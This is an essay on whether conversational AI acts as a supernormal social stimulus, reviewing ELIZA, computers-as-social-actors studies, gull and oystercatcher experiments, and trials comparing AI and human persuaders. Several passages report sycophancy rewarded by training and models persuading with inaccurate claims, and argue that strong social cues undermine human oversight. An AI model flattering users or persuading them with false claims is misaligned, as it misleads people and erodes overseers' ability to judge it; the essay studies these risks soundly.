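# AI as a supernormal social stimulus, and the limits of matching trust to reliability

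## The question and the argument behind it

A supernormal stimulus is an artificial or exaggerated cue that draws a stronger response than the natural object for which the response evolved or was learned. Ethologists first described the effect in animals. An artificial intelligence (AI) system that talks, listens and praises may similarly draw a stronger social response from people than other people do. If so, people may come to trust the system more than its accuracy warrants. This matters for AI safety because many plans for controlling AI systems depend on a person who watches the system and judges when to correct it.

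Researchers observed decades ago that people respond socially to something they know is a program. Joseph Weizenbaum wrote ELIZA, a program that conversed by typewriter, at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology in the mid-1960s. Its best-known script, DOCTOR, imitated a psychotherapist. In *Contextual Understanding by Computers*, Weizenbaum (1967) describes how his secretary asked to try the program, though she had watched him work on it for a long time and knew it was a machine. After typing a few sentences, she turned to him and said, "Would you mind leaving the room, please?"

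ELIZA was a simple program. It scanned each typed sentence for a key word, tried the patterns attached to that word, and when one fitted, rebuilt the person's own words into a reply. For example, one pattern matched any sentence about a family member who drinks, so the reply could mention that relative. If it found no key word, the program typed a remark with no content or reused something from earlier in the conversation. Weizenbaum chose psychotherapy because a therapist can plausibly seem to know almost nothing. A patient who mentions a boat ride and hears "Tell me about boats" assumes that the therapist has a purpose in asking, and so reads understanding into the reply.

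The secretary's request is only an anecdote, and it can be read in more than one way. Weizenbaum told people before their first session to pretend that they were talking to a psychiatrist, so some of the behaviour he saw was play-acting on request, and he noticed that the conversation quickly broke down once they dropped the role. The secretary may also have had other reasons for wanting her employer out of the room, though she probably wouldn't have needed privacy to type nonsense. By 1976 Weizenbaum was describing the effect as "powerful delusional thinking in quite normal people" (quoted in *Weizenbaum's secretary*, Berry and Ciston, 2024). "Delusional" seems the wrong word for a woman who knew she was typing to a machine. The story supports the narrower claim that people can know something is a machine and still respond to it socially.

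### The systems people talk to now

A chatbot is a program that converses in ordinary language. Most current ones run on a large language model, which learns from vast amounts of text how to continue a piece of writing. Developers then train the model further to answer questions and follow instructions. An AI companion is a chatbot that its makers sell, or its user treats, as a friend, a partner or a source of emotional support. Replika, one such service, has advertised on its website a companion "who cares" and is "Always on your side" (Monti et al., 2026). A voice mode lets the user talk aloud and hear spoken answers. The style of the voice can vary, and *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Extended Chatbot Use* (Fang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) compared text with a neutral voice and an engaging one. An avatar adds a picture, often an animated face or body. All of these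 supply social cues, which are features such as a voice, a face, praise or an attentive reply that people normally take as signs of another person's nature or intentions.

Developers design some of a model's manner deliberately, and some of it comes out of training on human approval. In the usual method, reinforcement learning from human feedback, people compare a model's answers, and training shifts the model towards the kind they preferred. People prefer accurate answers, but they also like agreement and praise, so the method rewards those too. Agreement or flattery at the expense of accuracy or good advice is called sycophancy. Gu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Why sycophantic LLMs may imperil interactive norms between humans*, argue that current training actively rewards compliance. They cite research in which eleven models endorsed users' actions about 50% more often than human respondents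 did, even when users described manipulative or harmful behaviour. That comparison does not isolate the cause, though training on approval is the obvious candidate.

A model's manner can still be changed after training. In *From Fixed to Flexible*, Jayasiriwardene, Zhou and colleagues (2026) built a chat window with eight sliders for traits such as vibrancy and subservience, and their software wrote the slider positions into the instructions sent to the model with each message. The same model, GPT-4.1, could seem like a reserved minimalist or an emotionally intense companion. ChatGPT has offered a menu of ready-made personalities since the release of GPT-5. A person's warmth is at least some evidence of goodwill, and much better evidence than warmth set with a slider.

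### Computers as social actors

In the 1990s two Stanford researchers, Reeves and Nass, followed up observations like Weizenbaum's with a programme of experiments. *The Media Equation* (Reeves and Nass, 1996) drew on thirty-five studies to make the sweeping claim that people treat computers, television and other media as they treat real people and places. The part of the claim about computers is known as "computers are social actors".

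Its founding experiment, from 1994, concerned politeness. People judge someone's work more kindly when that person asks for their opinion than when a third party does. In the experiment, a computer taught students facts about American culture, tested them, and then displayed praise for its own teaching. Students who rated the computer on the same machine gave it an average score of 5.6, while those who rated it on an identical machine in another room gave it 4.5. The computer had no voice or face, and its text never used the word "I". *The User-In-Context Framework* (2026) summarises other experiments in the series, which found that people applied gender stereotypes to computers and favoured a computer on their own team, even while denying that computers deserved social treatment.

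Reeves and Nass attributed this to evolution. For nearly all of human history, anything that acted socially was a person, so people never developed a separate way of responding to things that only seem to be people. Reeves and Nass granted that people can overcome the response by thinking, but only with effort, and less well when tired or busy. On this account, telling people they are dealing with a machine does little good, because they already know it.

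Almost thirty years passed before anyone repeated the politeness experiment directly. Heyselaar (2023), in *The CASA theory no longer applies to desktop computers*, followed the original scripts with 132 participants at Radboud University in the Netherlands, and both groups gave an average rating of 5.7. The original comparison had only ten people in each group, so the large gap it found was likely to be an overestimate. Heyselaar's sample was big enough to detect a medium-sized effect but could have missed a small one.

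Heyselaar acknowledges a possible flaw in her study, that participants may have been polite on both machines because people now assume computers share data. Both her groups were about as generous in their scores as the polite group of 1994, which fits that explanation but would fit equally well if Dutch students in 2022 simply liked the tutorial more. She favours a different explanation, that people responded socially in the early 1990s because hardly anyone had seen a computer do anything social, and that the response wore off as computers became ordinary. She expects the same to happen with chatbots. *The impact of college students' social anxiety on human-machine trust* describes a similar idea, a revised form of the theory in which people who deal with machines often enough build up separate habits for them, which gradually replace the habits they brought from human company.

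It is less clear how much of this applies to chatbots. Heyselaar tested only politeness, on a machine that the original experimenters had deliberately stripped of human features. Chatbots have many such features, which demonstrably affect how people respond. Klein (2025), in *The effects of human-like social cues on social responses*, pooled 142 papers, with 41,642 participants, on experiments that varied how human-like a text chatbot was. More human-like cues produced stronger social responses, by about 0.36 of a standard deviation, a small but fairly secure effect. The analysis compares chatbots with other chatbots, so it doesn't show how any of them compares with a person.

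*Psychological and behavioural responses in human-agent vs. human-human interactions* (Zhou, Corbett and colleagues, 2025) pooled 146 studies in which people dealt with either an artificial partner or an equally capable human one. People were less generous to the artificial partner, showed less moral concern for it, and found it less likeable and less competent. But they disclosed about as much about themselves to it as to the human partner, and were about as willing to depend on it. The studies end in 2024 and include simple rule-based programs, so they provide little evidence about the newest systems. They are still evidence against the idea that people respond to machines in every way as they respond to people.

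People also behave somewhat differently depending on whether they think they are talking to an AI or a human. In an experiment that Gu and colleagues describe, everyone talked to the same GPT-4 model, but the experimenters told some people that it was an AI and others that it was a human called Alex. Those who thought it was an AI were more demanding and showed less positive feeling. *Talking Past the Machine* (2026) cites research which found that politeness fades faster during a conversation with an AI than during one between people. So politeness, the behaviour that made the theory famous, may be the part of it that has held up least well.

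The evidence supports a weaker claim than the one Reeves and Nass made. People do respond to social cues from something they know is a machine, but the strength of the response varies with its kind, the cues, what people believe about their partner, and perhaps how new the technology is.

### Persuasion, fondness, trust and reliance

Discussions of AI's social pull often fail to distinguish between persuasion, liking, trust and reliance. A person is persuaded when a conversation changes their stated attitude or their behaviour. Suppose a man dislikes a chatbot and suspects its makers of political bias. He asks it about a proposed congestion charge in his city, checks the traffic figures it gives him against other sources, finds them correct and changes his mind about the charge. The conversation has persuaded him, but he likes and trusts the chatbot no more than before, and because he checked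 the figures, he did not rely on it either.

Fondness can also occur without trust or influence. For example, a woman chats with an AI companion every night and misses it when the service is down. She assumes that the company wants her subscription money, has never changed an opinion because of the chats, and would never take the companion's advice.

Trust is an attitude, the expectation that a system will serve one's aims when the outcome is uncertain. Gulati and Oliver (2026) write in *Why do we Trust Chatbots?* that trust between people involves a willingness to be vulnerable because one expects good intentions or behaviour from the other. Someone can trust a system without relying on it. He may believe that a chatbot would fill in his tax return correctly, while feeling nothing for it, and still take the papers to his accountant every year out of habit.

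Reliance is the behavior of acting on a system's output. A clerk whose employer makes her send out machine translations into a language she cannot read relies on the system every working day, even if she thinks the system is poor and resents it.

Researchers do not always use the words this way. Zhou and colleagues count relying on a partner under uncertainty as a form of "behavioural trust", which they analyse separately from "subjective trust", or how trustworthy people say the partner seems. Their evidence that people treat human and artificial partners alike was strong for behavioural trust and ambiguous for subjective trust. Similarly, an experiment in which a chatbot changes people's views on a tax does not show that they trust it, and a survey in which people call a companion their friend does not show whether they would follow its medical advice.

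### The argument

Much of the case for worry is already in Gulati and Oliver, a position paper that draws on earlier research and reports no experiments of its own. Factory operators, they observe, learn how far to trust a machine through training, fixed procedures and long experience of its performance. Users of chatbots go by fluency, apparent empathy, quick and confident replies, and ease of use, none of which is a measure of being right. With the idea of a supernormal stimulus added, and with oversight (checking what an AI system does, with the power to correct, limit or withdraw it) as the thing at stake, the argument runs:

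1. People respond to social cues even when they know that no person is behind them.
2. AI can supply such cues in a form that draws a stronger response than people do.
3. The response includes trust and reliance.
4. The strength of the cues does not track the system's accuracy.
5. The usual means of correcting trust do not reach a response of this kind.

Therefore, oversight that depends on users' judgement fails where the response is strong.

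Premise 2 goes beyond the older research. Reeves and Nass held that people respond to media as they do to real people, whereas a supernormal stimulus has to produce a stronger response. If premise 2 is false, a more modest argument remains, because ordinary social responses can also lead people to misplace trust, which confidence tricksters have always exploited. Premise 2 therefore matters more to how large and how new the problem is than to whether it exists.

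Premise 4 is that a system's charm does not indicate whether it is accurate or inaccurate. This is enough to pull people away from calibrated trust, which rises and falls with a system's reliability on the task at hand. If the warmest systems were also consistently the most accurate, people who trusted them for their warmth would do well by luck.

The argument depends heavily on premise 5. If people readily trusted a system less after a warning or a few visible errors, the other four premises would describe a minor problem that good information could fix. A label saying that the partner is an AI leaves the social cues unchanged, as *High- versus low-anthropomorphic-cue packages and health-information trust* points out, though it may change how people interpret them. The dispute about desktop computers is relevant here too. If the response is as automatic as Reeves and Nass believed, there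 is reason to expect that correction will often fail. If Heyselaar is right about novelty, familiarity may provide some of the correction without any warning, unless developers strengthen the cues faster than people get used to them.

The conclusion applies only to oversight that depends on the judgement of people who talk to the system. Social cues such as a warm voice don't affect an automatic test that scores a model's answers against known facts, and an auditor who reads logs without joining the conversation is exposed to far fewer of them.

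## Supernormal stimuli in animals, and the test for them in human social life

The best-known example of a supernormal stimulus comes from ethology, the study of animal behaviour. An adult herring gull has a yellow bill with a red patch near the tip of the lower half. A newly hatched chick begs by pecking at the patch, and the parent brings up food. To find out which features of the parent set off the pecking, the Dutch ethologist Niko Tinbergen and his colleague Perdeck showed chicks a series of slightly different model heads, and they published the results in 1950. Chicks pecked more at a flat cardboard head with a red spot than at one without. But they pecked most at a long, thin red rod with three white rings near its pointed tip, which hardly resembled a gull.

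Tinbergen and Perdeck did not test the difference statistically. Ross-Smith (2009), in *Pecking Response in Lesser Black-backed Gull Chicks Larus fuscus*, repeated the comparison with a closely related species on the island of Flat Holm. She hatched eggs in an incubator so that the chicks had never seen a parent, showed them one model at a time in random order, and counted pecks over 30 seconds. In a test with 31 chicks, the rod drew an average of 21.7 pecks and a flat card head drew 17.1. In a second test, with 22 chicks, the averages were 20.9 and 10.4. In a third, they were 22.0 and 20.1, too close to tell apart.

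The effect therefore seems real, but its size is unstable. The card head's score nearly doubled between two tests about a week apart. One possible reason is that an animal stays aroused for some minutes after seeing a strong model, so it responds more to a weak model shown next than it would to the weak model alone. Tinbergen (1948) had warned of this in *Social Releasers and the Experimental Method Required for Their Study*. In Ross-Smith's third test, almost all the other models had most of the rod's features, which may have kept the chicks excited, although she did give them breaks.

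The card head was also only a picture of a parent. Living gulls move and call, so these experiments do not show that a chick would leave its parent for a rod. The chicks may not have been begging from the rod. Ross-Smith describes earlier work by Conover and Miller, whose chicks peeped at model heads but stayed fairly quiet while pecking hard at rods. Conover and Miller concluded that the chicks mistook the rods for food.

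Textbooks simplify the history of the red-patch experiments. In Tinbergen's first experiment, chicks saw yellow-billed models with patches of various colours. Machteld (2013), a biologist who studied under Carel ten Cate at Leiden University, reports that Tinbergen left his data sheets at Leiden when he moved to Oxford. Ten Cate compared them with the published accounts and found that the accounts had diverged from the data over the years. The chicks had pecked more at a black patch than at a red one. Tinbergen later attributed this to having shown the red-patched model more often than the others, and he adjusted the figures to compensate.

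In 2009 ten Cate and colleagues reported running the experiment both ways. Red again failed to come first when they showed it more often than the other models, but it came first when they showed every model equally often. The chicks had lost interest in red because they saw it too often, as Tinbergen had guessed. He later described a corrected experiment but never ran it. These results concern the patch on an ordinary bill, so they neither support nor weaken the claim about the rod. They do show that a response to a strong cue can wear off with exposure, which is roughly what Heyselaar supposes happened to politeness toward computers.

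Eggs are a simpler case, because an experimenter can enlarge an egg without changing anything else about it. In *The Study of Instinct* (1951), Tinbergen described oystercatchers choosing between an egg of normal size, a gull's egg and a model much larger than either. They mostly chose the largest. According to the University of Groningen's *Baerends' eggs*, Tinbergen's pupil Gerard Baerends decorated about two hundred fake eggs with different patterns, made others that were square or gigantic, and swapped them for real eggs in a gull colony on the island of Terschelling. He found that herring gulls also had supernormal preferences for certain sizes and colours.

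### Key features that add up

Tinbergen argued that an innate response depends on only a few features of a situation, which he called sign stimuli. A robin defending its territory will attack a bundle of red breast feathers but ignore a complete stuffed young robin whose breast is still brown. A male stickleback, a small fish, eagerly courts a crude dummy with a swollen belly like that of a female full of eggs, but shows much less interest in a real dead stickleback with a flat belly.

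These examples show how little an animal needs in order to respond, but neither is a supernormal stimulus. The dummy drew a stronger response than a fish without the crucial feature, a swollen belly, whereas a live female ready to spawn has that feature and all the others. For a stimulus to draw a stronger response than the natural one, the effects of its features must also add up.

Tinbergen's evidence for this came partly from male grayling butterflies, which chase passing females and respond best to a model that is dark, near and fluttering. Experimenters could make a white, gliding model more attractive equally well by painting it dark or by making it flutter. Ethologists call this adding together of separate features heterogeneous summation. If a response works this way, an artificial object can draw a stronger response than the natural one by having more of a few features, even if it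 matches the rest poorly.

Ross-Smith tested this by adding the rod's features to the card head one at a time. White stripes raised the score by 6.7 pecks, a red bill by 3.6, a longer bill by 0.6 and a thinner one by 0.1. These add up to about 11 pecks, close to the 10.5 by which the rod, which had all four features, outscored the plain head. However, only the effect of the stripes was statistically significant. Hailman had earlier found in *Pecking of Laughing Gull Chicks* that an extremely long, thin bill did no better than a standard one with chicks of another species, which fits the small effects of length and thinness here.

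Adding more of a feature does not always increase the response. When Ross-Smith varied the thickness of the rod, pecking rose from 13.3 at one millimetre to 18.6 at three, then fell to 15.7 at twelve.

Tinbergen also limited his account to innate behaviour, because learning makes animals more selective. He cites Seitz's experiments on a cichlid fish, in which a male that grew up alone would court a silvery ball, while males that grew up among other fish courted only live females and ignored every dummy, however accurate. Human social behaviour involves a great deal of learning. If some of it still works by adding up features, a chatbot could draw a strong response by giving a lot of attention and praise, even though it has no body and no needs of its own. But a lifetime of dealing with real people could make users harder to fool, as growing up among other fish did for Seitz's males.

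### Peak shift

Learning can narrow a response, but it can also shift it beyond the stimulus the animal was trained on. Suppose an experimenter rewards a pigeon for pecking at a light of one colour but not for pecking at a similar colour. When the pigeon is later tested on a range of colours, it often pecks most at one it never saw in training, beyond the rewarded colour on the side away from the unrewarded one. Psychologists call this peak shift.

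A simple model explains it. Reward creates a tendency to respond, strongest at the rewarded stimulus and weaker for stimuli less like it. Lack of reward creates a tendency to hold back, which spreads out from the unrewarded stimulus in the same way. The animal's behaviour reflects the difference between the two. As an illustration, with invented numbers, put the stimuli on a scale x, with reward at 50 and none at 40, and let the tendency to hold back be 0.6 times as strong:

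net response = exp(−(x − 50)²/200) − 0.6 · exp(−(x − 40)²/200)

| Stimulus (x) | Tendency to respond | Tendency to hold back | Net response |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40 | 0.61 | 0.60 | 0.01 |
| 50 | 1.00 | 0.36 | 0.64 |
| 53.5 | 0.94 | 0.24 | 0.70 |
| 60 | 0.61 | 0.08 | 0.53 |
| 70 | 0.14 | 0.01 | 0.13 |

The response peaks near 53.5, although the animal was only ever rewarded at 50. Moving from 50 to 53.5 lowers the curve for responding by only 0.06, because that curve is almost flat near its top. The same move lowers the curve for holding back by 0.12, because that curve is steep there. Further out, the curve for holding back has little left to fall, and the response fades. Lynn, Cnaani and Papaj (2005), in *Peak Shift Discrimination Learning as a Mechanism of Signal Evolution*, describe peak shift as a preference that is "directional, but limited".

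By analogy, a person who has learned to confide in attentive listeners rather than distracted ones might respond best to a listener somewhat more attentive than any friend. On this model, though, a vastly more attentive listener would lose that advantage.

Some researchers regard peak shift and supernormal responses as the same phenomenon. Ross-Smith puts them on a continuum according to how much the response depends on experience.

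### Overshoot and resistance in evolution

Natural selection can produce a similar overshoot over many generations. *A Note on the Evolutionary Significance of "Supernormal" Stimuli* (Staddon, 1975) is an early treatment of the question. Oystercatchers that wasted weeks sitting on a pebble or an undersized egg left fewer young, so birds that preferred bigger eggs did better. Giant eggs did not exist, so no bird lost young by preferring them. The preference could therefore keep rising with size well past anything in nature, up to the limits of the bird's senses or body.

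A preference may also carry over from another part of life. Tinbergen and Perdeck suggested that the rod resembled a parent's bill as a crouching chick sees it from below. Ross-Smith made a model of that view, but chicks pecked at it no more than at the head in profile. She found some support for a different explanation, that chicks have an inborn preference for red, thin, striped food, as worms can be, but she could not rule out that the response is an accident of how their nervous system works.

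Once exaggerated cues become common and harmful, animals that resist them leave more young. In 1984 the zoologists John Krebs and Richard Dawkins described an arms race in which senders of signals evolve to manipulate receivers, and receivers evolve resistance, which the two zoologists called "sales-resistance". Birds that raise cuckoos are a partial example. Many of these hosts throw out eggs that look wrong, but *Cuckoos and cowbirds versus hosts* notes that even those hosts never reject the cuckoo chick, which looks nothing like their own young and has a much redder mouth.

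The cuckoo chick's red mouth was long a standard example of a supernormal stimulus, since it seemed to explain why a small bird would work so hard to feed a chick several times its size. Noble and colleagues (1999), in *The red gape of the nestling cuckoo*, tested this by reddening the mouths of the hosts' own nestlings. Robins, dunnocks and reed warblers gave the red-mouthed chicks no more food than the others in the nest. The experimenters also coloured entire broods of reed warblers, in case parents were dividing a fixed supply of food, and feeding rates still did not change. Tanaka, Morimoto and colleagues (2011), in *Rethinking visual supernormal stimuli in cuckoos*, objected that earlier experiments had not taken account of how birds see colour. That is a fair reason to test other species and colours, but it is not evidence that red mouths increase feeding.

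Results differ in other birds. Canaries gave more food to a chick whose mouth experimenters had reddened. Bell's vireos gave a single foreign nestling less than they gave a normal brood of four, and Rivers and colleagues (2014) concluded that it was an inadequate stimulus, probably because its begging did not match that of vireo chicks. An intruder with loud or vivid signals can therefore get less food than the parents' own brood, and a plausible story about an exaggerated cue is not enough to show that it works.

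### From birds to people

The historian Richard Burkhardt writes in *Dilemmas in the Constitution of and Exportation of Ethological Facts* that the early ethologists were troubled by the question of how alike the behaviour of two species must be before a finding about one holds for the other. The results with red mouths suggest caution even when applying a finding from one songbird species to another.

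The best-known attempt to apply the idea to people is the baby schema, which Tinbergen's colleague Konrad Lorenz proposed in 1943. Lorenz listed features that he thought trigger care in adults, including a large head, a high forehead, big eyes set low in the face, round cheeks and short, thick limbs. Dolls and cartoon animals often have these features in a more extreme form than any baby does. Because Lorenz named the features in advance, an experimenter can enlarge the eyes in a photograph by a known amount and test whether people respond more strongly, and at what point the response stops increasing.

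The psychologist Deirdre Barrett applied the idea far more widely in her 2010 book *Supernormal Stimuli*. Writing about it in The Scientist, she describes scrawny male chickadees that became popular with females once researchers had fitted them with little pointed caps, and extends the comparison to human overeating, sex and war. She acknowledges in an essay for the website Rorotoko that Tinbergen had written very little about humans. Barrett is fairly hopeful that people can resist supernormal stimuli because they have large brains, and she thinks that recognising such a stimulus is the most important step towards controlling oneself. If that holds for chatbots, it counts against the premise that the usual means of correcting trust do not work.

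Used this broadly, the term comes to mean little more than "very attractive". Even junk food, the usual example, is doubtful. People may overeat sweet and fatty food because of how the body regulates appetite, and not because they have a stronger preference for extra sweetness or fat. Price and convenience matter too. Someone may eat a whole packet of biscuits because it is on their desk, so overeating does not by itself show that a food is a supernormal stimulus.

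The same difficulty arises with chatbots. The psychologist Julian De Freitas has called AI companions "hyper attachment objects", a phrase close in spirit to Tinbergen's. But a companion that answers at three in the morning may be popular because nobody else is awake, and people might well prefer a friend if one were available.

### Three tests

The first test is whether people respond more strongly to the AI than to real people under a fair comparison. Tinbergen insisted that experimenters compare their best model with the live animal as well as with other models. A chatbot should likewise be compared with a person who is trying to do the same job with similar time and information, not with a bored, poorly paid stranger. The people responding to each should also have a similar need for company. Tinbergen noted that isolated captive animals will court almost anything, including a dead companion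 or a keeper's hand, because deprivation lowers the threshold for responding. A lonely person's devotion to a chatbot could similarly be due more to loneliness than to the chatbot's qualities.

The method of testing also affects how strong a preference appears. When Ross-Smith offered chicks a striped strip and a plain red one side by side, they pecked the striped one about 16 times and the plain one 1.4 times. When she showed models singly, a long, thin, red bill without stripes drew 14 pecks and the striped rod drew 22. The models differed somewhat between the two experiments, but a forced choice evidently can make a moderate preference look overwhelming. Testing options together can also hide a preference. Tinbergen's female butterflies seemed indifferent to whether males had their scent organs until he tested the males separately and found that the scented males had been making the females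 more receptive to the unscented ones too. A study in which people pick the better of two replies therefore measures something different from a study in which each person talks to only one partner.

A supernormal response should also keep growing as the cue goes beyond the human range. People responded more to more human-like chatbots in the experiments that Klein pooled, but this is not enough to pass the test, because a human-like manner only brings the machine closer to the natural stimulus. The test requires several levels of a cue, including some that no person could keep up, such as praise in every message or unlimited patience. The response may level off or reverse, as it did with the thicker rods. Figures that look almost human can repel people, an effect roboticists call the uncanny valley. A peak slightly past the human range would fit peak shift, while a steady climb would suggest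 an open-ended preference.

Finally, the response must no longer bring its normal benefit. A chick that pecks at a rod gets no food, and an oystercatcher that sits on a wooden egg hatches nothing. In human social life, confiding in someone tends to bring help, and believing a well-informed person tends to bring true beliefs. If a chatbot persuades people more than a human expert does because it gives them more and better evidence, they still get the benefit of listening to an expert. A widow who talks to a companion chatbot every evening and feels less alone also gets the normal benefit. Her case would meet this test only if the conversations made her lonelier over time, or if she began taking the chatbot's advice about her savings because its replies were kind.

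## Whether AI persuades better than people do

Persuasion suits these tests because researchers can give a chatbot and a person the same task and compare how much each persuades, relative to a control conversation. In the first such comparisons, AI had only a narrow or uncertain lead.

Salvi, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues (2025), in *On the conversational persuasiveness of GPT-4*, had 900 people debate questions such as whether students should wear school uniforms. Each debated either another participant or GPT-4 for about ten minutes, and some opponents were given the participant's age, gender, politics and other personal details. GPT-4 with those details raised the odds that a participant would move towards its side by 81%, compared with a human opponent who didn't have them. Without the details, GPT-4 raised the odds by 22%, which could easily have been chance. *Author Correction* (Salvi,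 Horta Ribeiro and colleagues, 2026) later fixed a calculation error, and the gap between the two versions of GPT-4 was no longer statistically significant, so the study doesn't establish that tailoring made GPT-4 more persuasive.

In *When Large Language Models are More Persuasive Than Incentivized Humans, and Why* (2025, also cited as Schoenegger et al.), Liu, Salvi and colleagues paid participants for correct answers in a ten-question quiz and paid human persuaders for steering them to an assigned answer, right or wrong. Participants chose the assigned answer 67.5% of the time when Claude 3.5 Sonnet argued for it and 59.9% of the time when a person did. The gap was about ten percentage points when the assigned answer was wrong and under four when it was right. DeepSeek v3 did not clearly beat people overall.

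Experienced debaters could still match some models. *This House Debates AI* (Belluzzo, Hackenburg and colleagues, 2026) tested Llama 3.1 405B, a 2024 model, against them in 100 formal debates, and independent raters gave the model 51.2% of the wins.

### Stronger opponents

Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026), in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, tested newer models against a wider range of people. They ran four experiments, covering 18,978 conversations with 6,923 participants, and preregistered each one, recording their plans before collecting any data. In the first three, a participant rated a position on British policy from 0 to 100, discussed it by text for a median of 14 minutes, and rated it again. The partner was either a person or one of several leading models instructed to argue from facts and evidence. The researchers did not tell participants which.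 A control group chatted with an AI about a non-political topic.

| Human persuaders | Selection and preparation | AI's lead (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Random laypeople | Ordinary members of a website for paid research participants | 8.2 |
| Selected laypeople | Winners of a four-round online persuasion tournament | 5.6 |
| Elite debaters | World championship debaters, with about five practice conversations each | 4.6 |
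| Professional canvassers | 19 fundraisers, with a median of about 10,000 career conversations | 5.9 |

The human experts had good reason to try hard, since they could win cash bonuses of £1,000. The canvassers also earned £140 an hour and had a week to study the issues. The experts still moved opinion by only 6.9 points more than the control conversation did, and the AI's effect was nearly twice as large.

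Some of the debaters then got a coaching tool that let them practise against the AI, review their past results and see what the AI would have written at key moments. Debaters trailed the AI in their own study by 6.0 points before coaching and by 4.1 points after it. No individual persuader in any group did better than the AI.

The fourth experiment measured behaviour with real money, though the sums were small. Participants received a £1 bonus and could give any part of it to Save the Children after a conversation with either Claude Opus 4.6 or one of 18 canvassers from a firm that had raised more than £800,000 for the charity. Compared with the control group, the canvassers increased the share of the bonus donated by 6.6 percentage points, and the AI increased it by 21.3.

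These comparisons come much closer to a fair test than comparisons with advertising do. Chen, Kalla and Le (2026) found in *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models* that leading models outperformed standard campaign advertisements, but an advertisement cannot answer an objection. In experiments that Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025) report in *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, a conversation with a model was also 41% to 52% more persuasive than a short written message from the same model.

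### Speed, length and the number of claims

In the contest with human experts, the AI's messages averaged 294 words and arrived in under a second. The elite debaters wrote about 54 words at a time and took a minute and a half over each message. To test how much length and speed mattered, Hackenburg and colleagues slowed a version of the AI by about 92 seconds per reply and adjusted its target length each day until its average came close to the debaters'. Its persuasive effect fell by 4.2 points, so it only tied with the coached debaters.

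Participants also rated their partners on 100-point scales. Slowing and shortening the AI's replies raised its rating for human-likeness by 7.5 points. Ratings for the strength of its arguments and for how much participants had learned each fell by about 11.8 points. If the AI had persuaded participants by seeming human, the restricted AI should have persuaded them more. Participants did feel less understood by it and enjoyed the conversation less, but these ratings fell by only about half as much.

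Hackenburg and colleagues attribute the AI's lead to the number of factual claims it made. They counted the statements in each conversation that a fact-checker could look up, and found about 37 for the unrestricted AI and 12 for the restricted one. Across 13 groups of conversations, some with people and some with AI, the average number of claims accounted for 89% of the variation in persuasive effect, and the number of accurate claims accounted for 75%. After adjusting for the number of claims, they could no longer detect any difference between AI and human persuaders.

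An R² based on 13 averages is weak evidence of how well the number of claims predicts any one person's change of mind. The restriction also changed the length and timing of the messages, as well as the number of claims. The number of claims predicted persuasion better than the number of words when the researchers put both into one model, but they had not varied the two separately.

The earlier experiments in *Levers* provide some independent support. Hackenburg and colleagues randomly assigned different instructions to models in conversations with 76,977 people. Telling a model to argue from facts and evidence made it 27% more persuasive than telling it only to be as persuasive as possible. Deep canvassing, in which a persuader draws out the other person's experiences and listens without judging, did worse than just telling the model to be persuasive. Personal information about the participant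 added less than half a point.

The instruction to use facts also made models less accurate. Under it, 62% of the claims made by one version of GPT-4o were accurate, compared with 78% under other instructions. The false claims themselves probably did not make the models more persuasive, since a model told to fabricate information was no more persuasive than one told to use facts. But this was a weak test, because the instruction to fabricate raised the share of inaccurate claims by only 2.5 percentage points. Either way, a model's persuasiveness was a poor guide to its accuracy, and several of the changes that improved persuasion made accuracy worse.

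The number of claims may also explain some of the older results. Salvi and colleagues told GPT-4 to write only one or two sentences at each stage of a debate, so its human opponents wrote more than it did. In the quiz, Claude wrote about 70 words per question and people wrote 14. Liu and colleagues attributed some of Claude's lead to extremely confident words such as "completely". In the later contest with experts, though, the AI used fewer such words than people did and still won.

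The explanation works less well for behaviour. Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions*, had models ask people to sign real petitions. In the second of two experiments, a conversation raised the share who signed by 19.7 percentage points on average. Of the eight strategies they tried, the one that relied on information about the issue changed attitudes the most but raised signing the least, by 16.2 points, compared with 23.7 for a strategy that combined all the others. Most of the extra signatures came from people who already supported the cause.

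The AI's success with donations may therefore have had a different cause. Donors rated the AI as more informative than the canvassers, but also as more empathetic and enjoyable, so its manner could have helped. The ratings could equally reflect a general sense of having been convinced. Hackenburg and colleagues slowed the AI down only in a study of attitudes, so their results don't show whether a slower AI would have kept its lead in fundraising.

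### A supernormal stimulus or more information

One argument for calling AI persuasion a supernormal stimulus starts from the effort people need to come up with reasons. Someone who can give a dozen reasons for a view has usually thought about it, so the number of reasons is some evidence of a strong case. An AI can produce dozens of reasons for either side with almost no effort. If listeners judge a case partly by the number of reasons, the AI is exaggerating that cue beyond what a person could manage, and the number no longer indicates how strong the case is.

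The tie at human speed is consistent with this. An oystercatcher would likewise have no reason to prefer a giant egg that had shrunk to normal size. The response also kept growing beyond the human range. Going from 12 claims to 37 is a little over one and a half doublings, and the restriction lowered the AI's effect by 4.2 points, so each doubling added about 2.6 points if the claims explain the whole difference. On this estimate, each extra claim adds less than the one before, but there is no sign yet of a peak like the one for the thickness of the red rod.

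The philosopher Robin McKenna makes a similar argument about public debate. *Persuasive Capacity, Not Persuasive Power* (McKenna, 2026) replies to Ari Deller, who worries that future models will produce arguments far more persuasive than any human's. McKenna thinks arguments of ordinary quality would be enough, because AI can produce more of them than anyone can examine. Even evolved defences against bad arguments may fail when there are too many. McKenna is writing about the whole supply of arguments, but a single chat could overwhelm a person in the same way.

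Alternatively, people may simply be weighing more information. A juror who hears twelve pieces of evidence will usually shift their opinion further than one who hears four, and this is appropriate. This explanation would also account for why participants said they had learned more from the unrestricted AI. Diminishing returns fit both accounts, since later evidence often overlaps with earlier evidence.

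The follow-up survey gives the information account slight support. Attitudes that people adopt without much thought tend to fade faster, so if the AI had mainly impressed people with volume, its effect should have faded faster than that of human persuaders. When Hackenburg and colleagues surveyed participants again after a median of ten months, the AI's effect had dropped from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' from 7.3 to 0.4. The AI therefore kept at least as large a share of its effect as people did, although the remaining human effect was too small to measure well. The effect on donations had disappeared within about five months.

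Participants were also poor at noticing false claims. The share of a partner's claims that were inaccurate barely correlated (0.05) with participants' sense that the partner had lied or made things up. A person who carefully weighs a false statistic but can't check it will also be misled, so this result doesn't show that participants were only counting claims.

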